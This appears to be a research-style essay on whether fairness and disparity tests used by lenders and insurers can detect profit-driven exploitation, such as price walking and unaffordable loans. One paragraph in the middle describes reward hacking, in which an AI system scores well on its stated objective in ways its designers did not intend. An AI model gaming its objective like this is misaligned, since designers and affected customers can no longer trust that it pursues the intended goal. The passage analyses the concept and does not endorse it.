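# Can tests for group disparities detect profit-driven exploitation by credit and insurance algorithms?

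## What do disparity tests measure, and what is profit-driven exploitation?

A disparity test compares a model's outcomes, such as approvals, prices or errors, between protected classes. These are groups that share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Many US lenders routinely run such tests on the models they use to approve and price loans, and some insurance supervisors want insurers to do the same. The tests grew out of discrimination law, but a model can also hurt customers in ways that have little to do with group membership. For example, a lender can make money on loans that borrowers struggle to repay, and an insurer can make money on customers who never check their renewal price. Whether a disparity test can detect such harm depends on what it compares and how one defines exploitation.

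### From prediction to price

Lenders and insurers train models on the records of past customers to make predictions about new ones. A lender usually predicts how likely a borrower is to default, or stop paying. An insurer usually predicts the cost of the claims a policyholder will make. Either firm may also predict how likely a customer is to leave for a competitor. The firm then uses these predictions to decide whether to approve a customer, what price to charge, and whom to send the next offer.

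The firm's objective, the quantity it trains or uses the model to maximise, links the prediction to the decision. The objective may be accuracy in predicting default or expected profit per customer. The same default forecast can serve different objectives. One bank may use it to turn away people who probably cannot repay, while another may use it to find the interest rate at which lending to them is still profitable.

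Upstart, a US platform that underwrites and prices consumer loans for partner banks, is an unusually well-documented example. Two advocacy groups worried that its use of data on applicants' education would hurt communities of color, and they and the company agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how Upstart decides on applications. An applicant must first meet the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank. A machine-learning model then predicts the probabilities that the applicant will default or repay early, which would reduce the interest collected. A pricing engine converts those probabilities into an annual percentage rate (APR). The applicant gets an offer if the APR falls within a lender's limits, and is denied at this stage only because the APR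 exceeds the maximum of every eligible lender.

In risk-based pricing, a firm sets the price by the expected cost of serving the customer, while in demand-based pricing it sets the price by what it predicts the customer will accept. For example, an insurer might expect two drivers to cost $600 a year each in claims. One compares quotes every year and pays $700. The other has renewed for nine years without comparing quotes and pays $900. The extra $200 covers no extra risk. A single premium can combine risk-based and demand-based pricing, and the customer cannot tell the two apart.

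### Measuring a gap

For yes-or-no decisions the standard measure is the adverse impact ratio:

$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{favourable-outcome rate of the protected class}}{\text{favourable-outcome rate of the comparison group}}$$

If a lender approves 54% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. Equal approval rates give a ratio of 1. The size of the disparity depends on which outcome is counted. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 96% of another has an approval ratio of 0.94, which looks close to equal, yet it refuses the first group two and a half times as often. A ratio also doesn't measure the overall level of the rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports lending experiments in which the ratio between income groups came close to 1 because one model's predicted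 default rate had jumped to about 40% in every group, twice the real rate.

Interest rates and credit limits are not yes-or-no outcomes, and for these analysts use the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{standardised mean difference} = \frac{\text{average for the protected class} - \text{average for the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation across everyone}}$$

Suppose Black borrowers pay 22% interest on average, white borrowers pay 20%, and the standard deviation among all borrowers is 8 percentage points. The standardized difference is 2 / 8 = 0.25. Measuring gaps in standard deviations lets an analyst compare a gap in interest rates with a gap in credit limits.

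Both of these are raw comparisons. The price gap after controls is the difference that remains between customers who are alike in certain other respects, and it comes out of a regression:

$$\text{price}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{class}_i + \gamma\,\text{controls}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *class* is 1 for members of the protected class and 0 for the comparison group, and β is the gap. β depends heavily on the choice of controls, because each control removes the part of the gap that it accounts for. If members of a class pay more because they have lower credit scores, controlling for credit scores removes that part of the gap. The Upstart monitor deliberately did not control for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) explains that a legitimate criterion may still have a substitute that produces a smaller gap.

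Relman Colfax set two conditions for acting on a gap. The gap had to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large at most about 5% of the time. It also had to be practically significant, which the firm defined as an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardised mean difference above 0.30. The lender with approval rates of 54% and 60% has a ratio of exactly 0.90, so its gap is not quite practically significant by that measure. Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the number of applicants. With 200 in each group, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors wide, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

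The four-fifths rule sets a looser and much better-known threshold. It comes from 1978 employment guidelines, quoted in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which say that federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Designers of fairness software later turned the rule into a formula that supposedly defines illegal discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) objects that the formula has no such standing. Agencies short of resources use the rule to screen employment matters outside court. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find against the defendant, and judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*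 (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) points out that the agency behind the rule has itself called it "merely a rule of thumb".

### When nobody has recorded race

All these measures presuppose that the analyst knows who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, data on applicants' protected traits are generally unavailable, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022). Analysts therefore estimate race, usually from names and addresses. One common method has the unwieldy name of Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts for the first name and the neighbourhood:

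$$P(r \mid s, f, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\; P(f \mid r)\; P(g \mid r)$$

where *r* is the racial group, *s* the surname, *f* the first name and *g* the location. Take a surname that Black and white people share in equal numbers, and a first name equally common in both groups. If a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the estimate moves from 50% to 75% Black.

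The formula assumes that first names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true. Wrong guesses about race can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the real one. Relman Colfax did not test outcomes for American Indian or multiracial applicants because it could not estimate membership of those groups reliably enough.

### The legal case around the numbers

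A disparity between groups is not illegal by itself. Two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, prohibit discrimination in lending. Courts and agencies have long read both to cover disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected class. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in such a case. The plaintiff first shows that the practice produces unequal outcomes for a protected class. The defendant can then offer a business justification, arguing that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, another model with a smaller disparity, would serve the same need.

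Disparity tests supply evidence only for the first step. In Upstart's case, the monitor, Relman Colfax, reported lower approval rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants in early 2022, but only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. It assumed that Upstart could show business need, since meaningfully accurate prediction of default and early repayment would probably suffice. It added that the law has not settled which interests count as legitimate in credit. Watkins and colleagues describe regulators as asking whether a lender's model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value, which they define as "generally, profit". On that reading, a model's profitability counts in the lender's favour, wherever the profit comes from.

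The search for an alternative depended on how equal performance was defined. Because no model's future accuracy is certain, Relman Colfax accepted any alternative whose likely performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's, but conceded that a court might require a closer match. It found a model that would probably have qualified and would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants, but by then Upstart had replaced the model under study. The monitorship ended at an impasse in March 2024. Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) reports approval disparities for Black applicants and no disparities in pricing.

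The disparate impact doctrine is now less secure. An executive order denounced it in April 2025, and a 2026 change to the federal credit rules has made its status in lending even less certain.

### Colorado's unfinished test

States regulate most US insurance, and Colorado's attempt to write a disparity test for insurers shows how hard it is to settle the details. A 2021 Colorado statute forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The list does not include age. The ban covers insurers' use of algorithms, predictive models and outside data such as credit scores and shopping habits.

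In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a test for life insurers. Under its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer using such outside data would estimate each applicant's race by the name-and-address method and run two regressions, one on approvals and one on the premium per $1,000 of cover. The insurer could control only for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would trigger further investigation. These thresholds and the Upstart monitor's cut-off of 0.90 are conventions, and they can give different results. Approval rates of 54% and 60% would pass the Upstart monitor's test, but would trigger further investigation in Colorado if the gap survived the controls.

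For the further investigation, the insurer would fit its model twice, with and without estimated race, and compare each external variable's weight in the two versions. Any variable whose weight differed would count as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix the problem. Read literally, this standard would fail nearly every external variable, because adding a variable to a regression nearly always shifts the other weights a little.

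Five years after the statute, Colorado has still not adopted the draft. It has adopted a governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, which covers boards, documentation and risk management. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the state extended the rule from life insurers to car and health insurers in 2025 and required full compliance by July 2026. The rule also requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports, though the state has no official testing standard. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from that item in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but told them to expect it in later years. The Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026 and dropped that expectation. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the waiver now covers life, car and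 health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules.

*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports a plan that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions. The national association of state insurance commissioners is expanding a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

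### Exploitation, with or without intent

Profit-driven exploitation is profit that a firm gains by leaving customers worse off through their need, misunderstanding or inertia. If a driver with three recent accidents pays a high premium because she costs a lot to insure, the insurer is not exploiting her. A borrower who takes out a sensible loan and then loses his job ends up worse off, but this is not exploitation either, because the lender has not profited from his misfortune and may well lose money on the loan. Depending on the case, "worse off" may mean worse off than with no deal, or than with the deal the customer would have chosen if they had understood the terms and alternatives.

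The closest thing in US financial law is the ban on "abusive" conduct in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. As Gillis and colleagues summarise it, a firm acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm. Exploiting misunderstanding fits this wording well, and exploiting need often will. Exploiting inertia is harder to fit, since a customer may understand a renewal notice and still not get round to switching.

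Vulnerability is a circumstance that makes a person easier to harm, such as low financial resilience or a poor understanding of the product. It can overlap with a protected trait. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people who receive public assistance, many of whom have little money to fall back on. But bereavement, irregular pay and trouble with percentages are not protected traits, and a firm that compares outcomes by race and sex does not group its customers by any of them.

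A firm can cause this harm without anyone there intending it. Suppose a card issuer trains a model to predict yearly profit per customer and mails its offers to the people with the highest scores. Two customers have the same risk of default. One always pays on time and brings in $40 a year. The other brings in the same $40 but also forgets the due date five times a year and pays a $30 fee each time, for a total of $190. The model ranks the forgetful customer first, because it counts the fees as the issuer's income and doesn't subtract the customer's loss. The data don't have to record forgetfulness directly. They only have to contain some pattern of past behaviour that tends to go with late payment, and the engineers may never learn what that pattern stands for.

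AI researchers use the term reward hacking for a related problem, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that consumer credit has supplied measured examples of such failures for at least a decade. Its examples are unequal effects on protected groups, so they support the general mechanism but do not show how common exploitation is. Reward hacking also differs from the card issuer's case because a designer who discovers it usually wants to fix it, whereas the issuer got the profit it wanted.

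Profit-driven exploitation takes three main forms in credit and insurance. A lender can profit from loans that borrowers cannot afford if interest, fees and collections bring in more than defaults cost. A firm can profit from customers' mistakes by targeting offers and terms at people who will misjudge what a product will cost them. An insurer can charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave, often through price walking, which means raising a customer's price at each renewal for reasons other than risk or cost.

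## Why can a harmful model pass every group comparison?

A disparity test compares group averages, and a firm can do a great deal of harm without pushing those averages far apart. Suppose that a share *v* of a group is vulnerable, and that a firm overcharges each vulnerable person by *d* pounds and overcharges nobody else. The average loss in that group is then *v* times *d*. If *v*₁ is the vulnerable share of the protected class and *v*₀ that of the comparison group, the gap between the average losses is

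$$v_1 d - v_0 d = (v_1 - v_0)\,d$$

If the two shares are equal, the gap is zero however large *d* is. The test would then give the same result for a firm that overcharges nobody as for one that overcharges a third of its customers by £1,000 each.

### A £3 gap and a £3.15 million loss

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 customers in the protected class and 50,000 in the comparison group, all of whom pose the same risk, and that £400 is a proper premium for each of them. The insurer charges vulnerable customers £500 and everyone else £400. Vulnerable customers make up 33% of the protected class and 30% of the comparison group, so the average overcharge is £33 in the protected class and £30 in the comparison group. The average premiums are £433 and £430, a ratio of about 1.007. The insurer has overcharged 31,500 people by £100 each, a total of £3.15 million.

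This gap is too small to fail the tests described earlier. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers set its threshold at 5% of the premium, and here the gap is 0.7%. The standardised mean difference is about 0.06, far below the Upstart monitor's cut-off of 0.30. With 100,000 customers, the gap is statistically significant but not practically significant.

A much larger overcharge would also pass. If the vulnerable shares stay the same, the gap reaches 5% only when the insurer overcharges each vulnerable customer by about £1,333, more than three times the proper premium, for a total of £42 million. If the overcharge stays at £100, the gap reaches 5% only when the vulnerable share of the protected class rises from 33% to 51.5%.

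The test misses most of the harm because subtracting one group's average loss from the other's cancels the loss they share. Both groups lose an average of at least £30 per customer, or £3 million in total, and only the remaining £150,000 appears as a difference between them. Dividing by the whole premium makes that difference look even smaller, since most of each premium pays for real cover. The averages also hide differences within each group, where roughly two-thirds of customers pay the right price and the rest pay 25% too much. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) say one of the main limits of fairness measures is that a decision-maker can treat groups equally while leaving great inequality within them.

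The formula applies when vulnerable people lose the same amount in both groups. If they don't, the gap is *v*₁*d*₁ − *v*₀*d*₀, which can be large even when the shares are equal. How much of the harm a test detects therefore depends on how closely vulnerability follows group membership, which varies by market.

### Closing the gap by adding harm

Suppose the insurer decides to close the £3 gap anyway. It could charge everyone in the protected class £3 less, which would cost it £150,000, or everyone in the comparison group £3 more, which would bring in £150,000. Either change makes the averages equal and the ratio exactly 1, so both get the same score on a disparity test, but the price cut reduces the total harm to £3 million and the price rise increases it to £3.3 million. Basing prices on group membership would normally break discrimination law, but a model trained to shrink the gap can reach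 the same averages by putting more weight on a neutral variable that is more common in the comparison group.

Philosophers call this levelling down: making two groups more equal by making one worse off and the other no better off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. It estimates the diabetes risk of 18,000 Americans from national health survey data, and assumes that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%. Under that rule, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group instead, they would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. This change would benefit nobody. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would undergo a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between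 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test they need.

Equalising error rates causes the same problem. Under the 1.5% rule, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who have it. They could bring both figures to 0.7% by lowering the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients, but they would again be screening white patients who don't need it and turning away Asian patients who do.

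Equal rates harm some people and help no one here because there are enough tests for everyone who needs one. Where resources are scarce, parity can move a benefit from one group to another, sometimes with little overall loss. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for free rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse and so cost more to transport. The most efficient plan gave Black residents about 30% of the rides and produced 730 extra court appearances, compared with 710 when they received half the rides.

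Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved a more general result about levelling down. They studied a support vector machine, a model that sorts people into positive and negative decisions by drawing a boundary between them. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive decision. They then limited the disparity between two groups and worked out what happens as the limit tightens. (Strictly, they limited a stand-in that is easier to compute, the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the boundary.)

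Over some ranges, tightening the fairness limit changes nobody's decision and only worsens the model's fit to the data. At certain points, somebody loses a positive decision and nobody gains one. Always choosing the fairer classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which rules out an option if another is better for some people and worse for none. On a standard set of US census records, the welfare of women and men rose and fell irregularly as the limit tightened, and some fairer classifiers left the groups worse off than less fair ones did.

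This shows that levelling down can happen, but not how often it would happen in lending. Hu and Chen also assumed that a positive decision always benefits the person who gets it. Even under that assumption, which favours parity, fairer classifiers can do worse.

Other research also finds that reducing disparities can leave people worse off. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which requiring equal impact reduces firms' incentive to invest in accurate models, which can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group. In environmental policy, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) reports that a low-disparity policy benefited subgroups less than a policy designed to maximise welfare. The low-disparity policy needed a budget of at least 30% to benefit low-poverty areas as much as the welfare-maximising policy would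 have with 20%.

### When approval does harm

The adverse impact ratio treats approval as the favourable outcome. This makes sense for a job or a cheap mortgage, but a borrower who cannot afford a loan may be better off without it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of each group, and a quarter of those borrowers end up worse off than if it had refused them. The ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the lender had approved only 54% of the protected class, the obvious remedy would be to approve more of them. That would add to the harm if the extra loans went to people who would struggle to repay.

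Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, built a model to study this problem. Each person has a baseline utility *b* if refused and *a* + *b* if selected, and *a* can be negative. They judged the results by a formula called alpha fairness:

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha}$$

where *u* is a person's final utility, and a sum of logarithms replaces the formula when α is 1. When α is zero, this simply adds up everyone's utility. As α rises, the worst-off people count for more.

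In one scenario, some people in the protected class would lose from getting a mortgage because they would fail to repay it and face eviction. The benefit of getting a mortgage is spread evenly from −0.5 to 1 across that class, so a third of its members would lose. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, equal approval rates require it to approve 80% of the protected class, although only 67% would gain. At least 13% of the class would therefore get a mortgage that leaves them worse off. Chen and colleagues found that no value of α justifies this policy.

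The figures are illustrative and depend on the assumption that the lender first approves the people who would benefit most. A lender that ranked applicants by profit might approve them in a different order, and then more than 13% would lose. In the paper's scenarios where selection helps people, parity often results in selecting too few people from the protected class. That class starts from a lower baseline, so at α = 1, a widely used setting, the best policy typically selects a larger share of it than of everyone else. A regulator cannot tell from approval rates alone whether parity leads to too many approvals or too few, because the rates don't measure how approval affects people.

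A lender can also satisfy measures based on repayment by approving harmful loans. Predictive value parity requires the same proportion of approved borrowers to repay in each group. If one group's borrowers repay at a higher rate, the lender can restore parity by approving applicants from that group who are less likely to repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the most profitable way to comply is sometimes to lend to the members of one group who are most likely to default and refuse those most likely to repay.

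Some pricing research assumes that buying is good for the buyer. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) simulates a market in which a government taxes firms that sell to one group more than another. It defines fairness as one minus the gap between the groups' probabilities of buying, and social welfare as profit multiplied by fairness. If both groups are equally likely to buy, fairness is 1 and social welfare equals profit. A firm that made more money from its customers' mistakes would therefore raise social welfare under this definition, as long as both groups stayed equally likely to buy. The definition may suit markets such as healthcare, where the main worry is that some people go without, but it does not account for purchases that leave the buyer worse off.

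### When controls hide the overcharge

Controlling for other variables helps separate the effect of risk from that of race, but the results are misleading if the firm uses one of those variables to exploit people.

Suppose an insurer adds £100 to the £400 premium of anyone who has been a customer for more than five years. These long-standing customers make up 60% of the protected class and 20% of the comparison group. The average premiums are £460 and £420, a gap of 9.5%, nearly twice Colorado's threshold. The analyst then controls for how long each person has been a customer. The regression now compares long-standing customers, who all pay £500, only with one another, and does the same for newer customers, who all pay £400. The measured gap falls to zero, although no customer's premium has changed.

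Whether controlling for a variable hides exploitation depends on why that variable predicts the price. Past claims predict an insurance premium largely because they predict future claims, but how long a customer has stayed with an insurer may predict it only because the insurer charges loyal customers more. Many variables predict both a firm's costs and how much it can profit from exploiting a customer. A history of late payments suggests that a borrower may default, which is a real cost to the lender, but it also suggests that she will pay a lot of late fees. An analyst who controls for late payments removes both effects from the comparison.

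*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy 2024) gives an example from employment. A company uses an algorithm to predict which staff will add most to profit, and promotes them. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha because the algorithm predicts she is more likely to have children, and Jamal because it predicts he is more likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profit as intended. Among employees with the same expected family duties, the difference in promotions may well disappear, but Lakisha and Jamal still lose the income and status that promotion would have brought.

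Colorado's draft avoided most of this problem by allowing only a few controls, but one of them was age. If older customers compare prices less often, controlling for age would hide part of an overcharge aimed at people who don't compare prices. Leaving out controls also creates a problem, because a raw gap mixes overcharging with real differences in risk. An analyst who finds a raw gap of 9.5% still has to work out how much of it reflects the cost of claims.

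### When the search for alternatives protects the profit

Even when a test does find a gap, the search for a less discriminatory alternative may leave the exploitation in place. When performance means profit, the search amounts to this problem:

$$\min_f\ |\text{gap}(f)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{profit}(f) \ge \text{profit}(f_0) - t$$

where *f*₀ is the existing model, *f* is a possible replacement, and *t* is the loss of profit that the firm has to tolerate.

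The insurer with the £3 gap collects £43.15 million in premiums. Suppose it has to tolerate a loss of up to 1% of that, or about £430,000, to adopt an alternative. Charging the protected class £3 less would cost £150,000, so that option qualifies. Charging the comparison group £3 more also qualifies, because it raises profit. Ending the overcharge would close the gap and remove all the harm, but it fails because it would cost £3.15 million. Under this constraint, the money the insurer takes from vulnerable customers counts as performance that any alternative has to match.

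The Upstart monitor judged alternative models by the accuracy of their predictions. This kind of search doesn't protect the overcharge in the same way, but it doesn't test for it either. It varies the prediction model, and the exploitation may lie in how the firm uses the predictions to set prices.

Kasy and Abebe object that many definitions of fairness judge merit by the decision-maker's own objective. They focus on predictive parity, which in their version requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. Suppose a lender can predict perfectly which applicants will be profitable, and approves exactly those applicants. Every borrower in every group is then profitable, so the lender satisfies predictive parity, even if all the profit comes from late fees.

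The proof requires perfect prediction, a firm that maximises profit without constraints, and a yes-or-no measure of merit. With imperfect predictions, a lender that maximises profit can violate predictive parity. Kasy argues that the leading definitions of fairness still nearly hold when profit is near its maximum. The adverse impact ratio, by contrast, compares approval rates without regard to merit, and a lender that maximises profit can fail it badly. But the lender can then offer a business justification that can rest on profit.

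An alternative is to put the customer's gain or loss into the decision itself. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied a decision-maker who approves a person whenever

$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,w \ge 0$$

where *p* is the profit from approving that person, *w* is the change in his or her welfare, and λ is the weight on welfare. Suppose a loan would earn a lender £200 and leave the borrower £300 worse off. With equal weights the total is negative, so the lender refuses the loan. With λ at zero, only profit counts and the lender approves it.

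They then proved that maximising profit under a limit on the gap in approval rates is equivalent to using this rule with made-up values of *w*. These are zero or positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative for everyone in the advantaged group. Under parity, a loan that costs a disadvantaged borrower £300 can therefore count as a gain for her, and a loan that rescues an advantaged borrower's business can count as a loss. The result assumes that one can add up separate welfare scores for individuals. The made-up values may be a reasonable approximation if group membership is a good guide to who benefits from a loan, but they may be badly wrong if the harm depends on something else, such as a borrower's savings.

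Rolf and colleagues also showed that the first improvements in welfare cost the least profit. They tested this on about 40,000 YouTube videos, using engagement as a stand-in for profit and video quality, scored by how well a video avoided conspiracy theories, as a stand-in for welfare. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Once the policy put most of its weight on quality, a further 0.3% gain in quality reduced engagement by 5.2%. They did not measure the welfare of real borrowers, so the figures may be quite different in credit. But if the same pattern holds there, a rule that lets a lender reject any loss of profit lets it refuse even the improvements that would cost it least.

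### Would equalising something else help?

*Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) bears on whether equalising a better quantity would fix these problems. It tries several quantities in a model of pricing. In the model, a seller uses past sales to estimate how demand in each of two groups responds to price, then charges each group the most profitable price.

The first fairness requirement studied was that demand estimates be equally accurate for each group, a standard approach in machine learning. Usually the seller can predict one group's demand better because that group's data are less noisy. The seller cannot remove the noise from the other group's data, so it has to equalise the errors by making its better estimate worse. It can do this by either overstating or understating how strongly the better-predicted group reacts to price. Both errors satisfy the requirement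 and fit the data equally well, but they have opposite effects on customers.

Suppose that 100 people would take a product if it were free, that one fewer buys for every £1 on the price, and that the product costs nothing to make. The most profitable price is £50. A seller that overestimates the reaction to price by a quarter charges £40, and one that underestimates it by a quarter charges about £67. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is £1,250 at a price of £50, £1,800 at £40, and £556 at £67. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that if software picks one of the two solutions at random, consumers lose on average as the requirement begins to tighten.

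They also tried slightly narrowing the gap between the two groups' prices or purchase rates. The results depended on whether the seller applied the requirement when estimating demand or when setting prices. When the groups had similar market sizes and had faced similar prices in the past, consumers did better if the seller applied the price requirement when estimating demand, or the purchase-rate requirement when setting prices. Two firms could therefore adopt the same definition of fairness but charge different prices.

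A cap on the highest price that any group pays gave clearer results. This approach is in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off. The cap had the same effect at either stage and left consumers better off. It could also raise profit if a poor estimate had led the seller to charge one group more than the most profitable price.

These results come from a simple model with two groups, straight-line demand and a seller that maximises profit. The model calculates consumer surplus from the demand curve, so a customer who buys a product because she misunderstands it counts as one who values it highly. Even a direct measure of consumer surplus can miss exploitation if it relies on purchases to show how much people value a product.

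In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) asked whether following any of the usual parity rules could be equivalent to maximising social welfare. They compared two designers of an algorithm. One maximises accuracy subject to a parity rule, such as equal decision rates or equal error rates. The other maximises social welfare, and may give extra weight to the group that is worse off. In their main example, doctors know only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. If 90% of one group need treatment and 90% of the other do not, the welfare designer treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so 90% of patients get the right decision. A designer who must equalise error rates has to treat both groups at the same rate, and then only 50% of patients get the right decision, whatever that rate is.

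This conflict is provably general. For every welfare rule and every parity rule covered by the proof, there is some population in which the two designers choose differently. The proof's only condition on people's interests is that the same decision does not suit everyone. The two designers can still agree in some populations. For example, if 90% of both groups needed treatment, both designers could treat everyone.

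Another approach is to build welfare into the group comparison. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives the best decision rules for fairness measures based on how each decision affects people, including measures that consider only the worst-off group. On a worst-off-group measure, the insurer in the earlier example would score a loss of £33, the average in the protected class. Charging the comparison group £3 more would not improve the score, while ending the overcharge would reduce the loss to zero. The measure therefore doesn't reward levelling down, and it counts harm common to both groups. But it still averages within each group, so the £33 doesn't show that a third of the class lose £100 each. It also requires measuring customers' losses, which a standard disparity test doesn't do.

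### Judging the tests by their own aim

Defenders of disparity tests can reply that the tests were designed to detect discrimination, which is a different wrong from exploitation. Suppose another insurer also overcharges its customers by £3.15 million in total, but does so by charging every member of the protected class £63 extra and the comparison group nothing extra. A disparity test would distinguish this insurer from the first, because the average premiums are now £463 for the protected class and £400 for the comparison group, a gap of 16%, while a regulator who looked only at total harm could not tell the two apart.

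Some of the critics accept part of this reply. Liang and Lu write that parity rules that conflict with social welfare are not necessarily misguided, but need another justification. Discrimination law supplies a plausible one, which is that people have a claim not to be treated worse because of their race, whatever the effect on total welfare. Kasy wants researchers to study how algorithms affect the distribution of welfare, but agrees that bias is one of the causes of unequal welfare and so a possible place to intervene.

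The reply is convincing when a regulator uses the tests to look for discrimination, but less so when people defend parity as a way to help disadvantaged groups, because parity can also hurt those groups, as in the mortgage scenario. The reply also gives no reason to treat passing the tests as evidence that customers pay a proper price.

The reply also doesn't address what happens when a firm turns the measure into a target. If a manager tells an engineer only to close the £3 gap, the engineer can charge the protected class £3 less or the comparison group £3 more, and the second option leaves the company £300,000 better off.

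## How can a lender profit from loans that borrowers cannot afford?

An insurer that overcharges its customers gains from every premium they pay. A lender's gain from an unaffordable loan is less obvious, because borrowers who cannot afford a loan often fail to repay it, and a default looks like a loss for the lender. But the lender only needs to collect more along the way than it lent and spent:

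$$\text{profit} = C - L - K$$

Here *C* is everything the lender collects, *L* is the sum it lends, and *K* is its costs, such as staff, funding and debt collection. *C* includes interest, late fees, any principal the borrower repays, and the resale value of repossessed goods. It also includes rollover fees, which a borrower pays to put off repaying the principal.

Suppose Ben borrows £300 for a month at a fee of £100. He can't repay the £300 when it falls due, so he pays the fee and rolls the loan over. He pays another £100 in each of the next three months, then defaults on the whole £300. The lender has collected £400 in fees, £100 more than it lent. If a thousand customers did the same, the lender would make £100,000 before costs, even though all of them defaulted.

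### Default, profit and harm

Ben's loan is one of several ways in which the same £300 can turn out:

| Borrower | What happens | Default? | Lender's gain before costs | Effect on the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Repairs her car, keeps her job, and repays £300 plus one £100 fee | No | £100 | Better off |
| Ben | Pays four £100 fees, then defaults on the £300 | Yes | £100 | Worse off |
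| Carol | Pays four £100 fees, then repays the £300 by falling behind on her rent | No | £400 | Worse off |
| Dan | Pays nothing | Yes | −£300 | Possibly better off |

A model that predicts default would group Asha with Carol and Ben with Dan, while one that predicts profit would rank Carol first and rate Asha and Ben as equally good customers. Neither model would identify Ben and Carol as the two people the loan is likely to hurt. A lender that turned away everyone likely to default would still lend to Carol, and a lender that maximised profit would seek more borrowers like her.

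Default itself may do less damage than people assume. *Do Defaults on Payday Loans Matter?* (Mann, 2014) studied payday loans, which are small, expensive loans usually due on the borrower's next payday. US regulators were then considering requiring payday lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay, on the premise that defaulting harms them. Mann found that credit scores changed over time in much the same way for borrowers who defaulted as for those who did not. This is evidence against using default as a measure of harm, but credit scores also miss some harms. If Carol fell behind on rent, her score might not fall at all, since landlords often don't report late payments.

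### A model that forecasts collections

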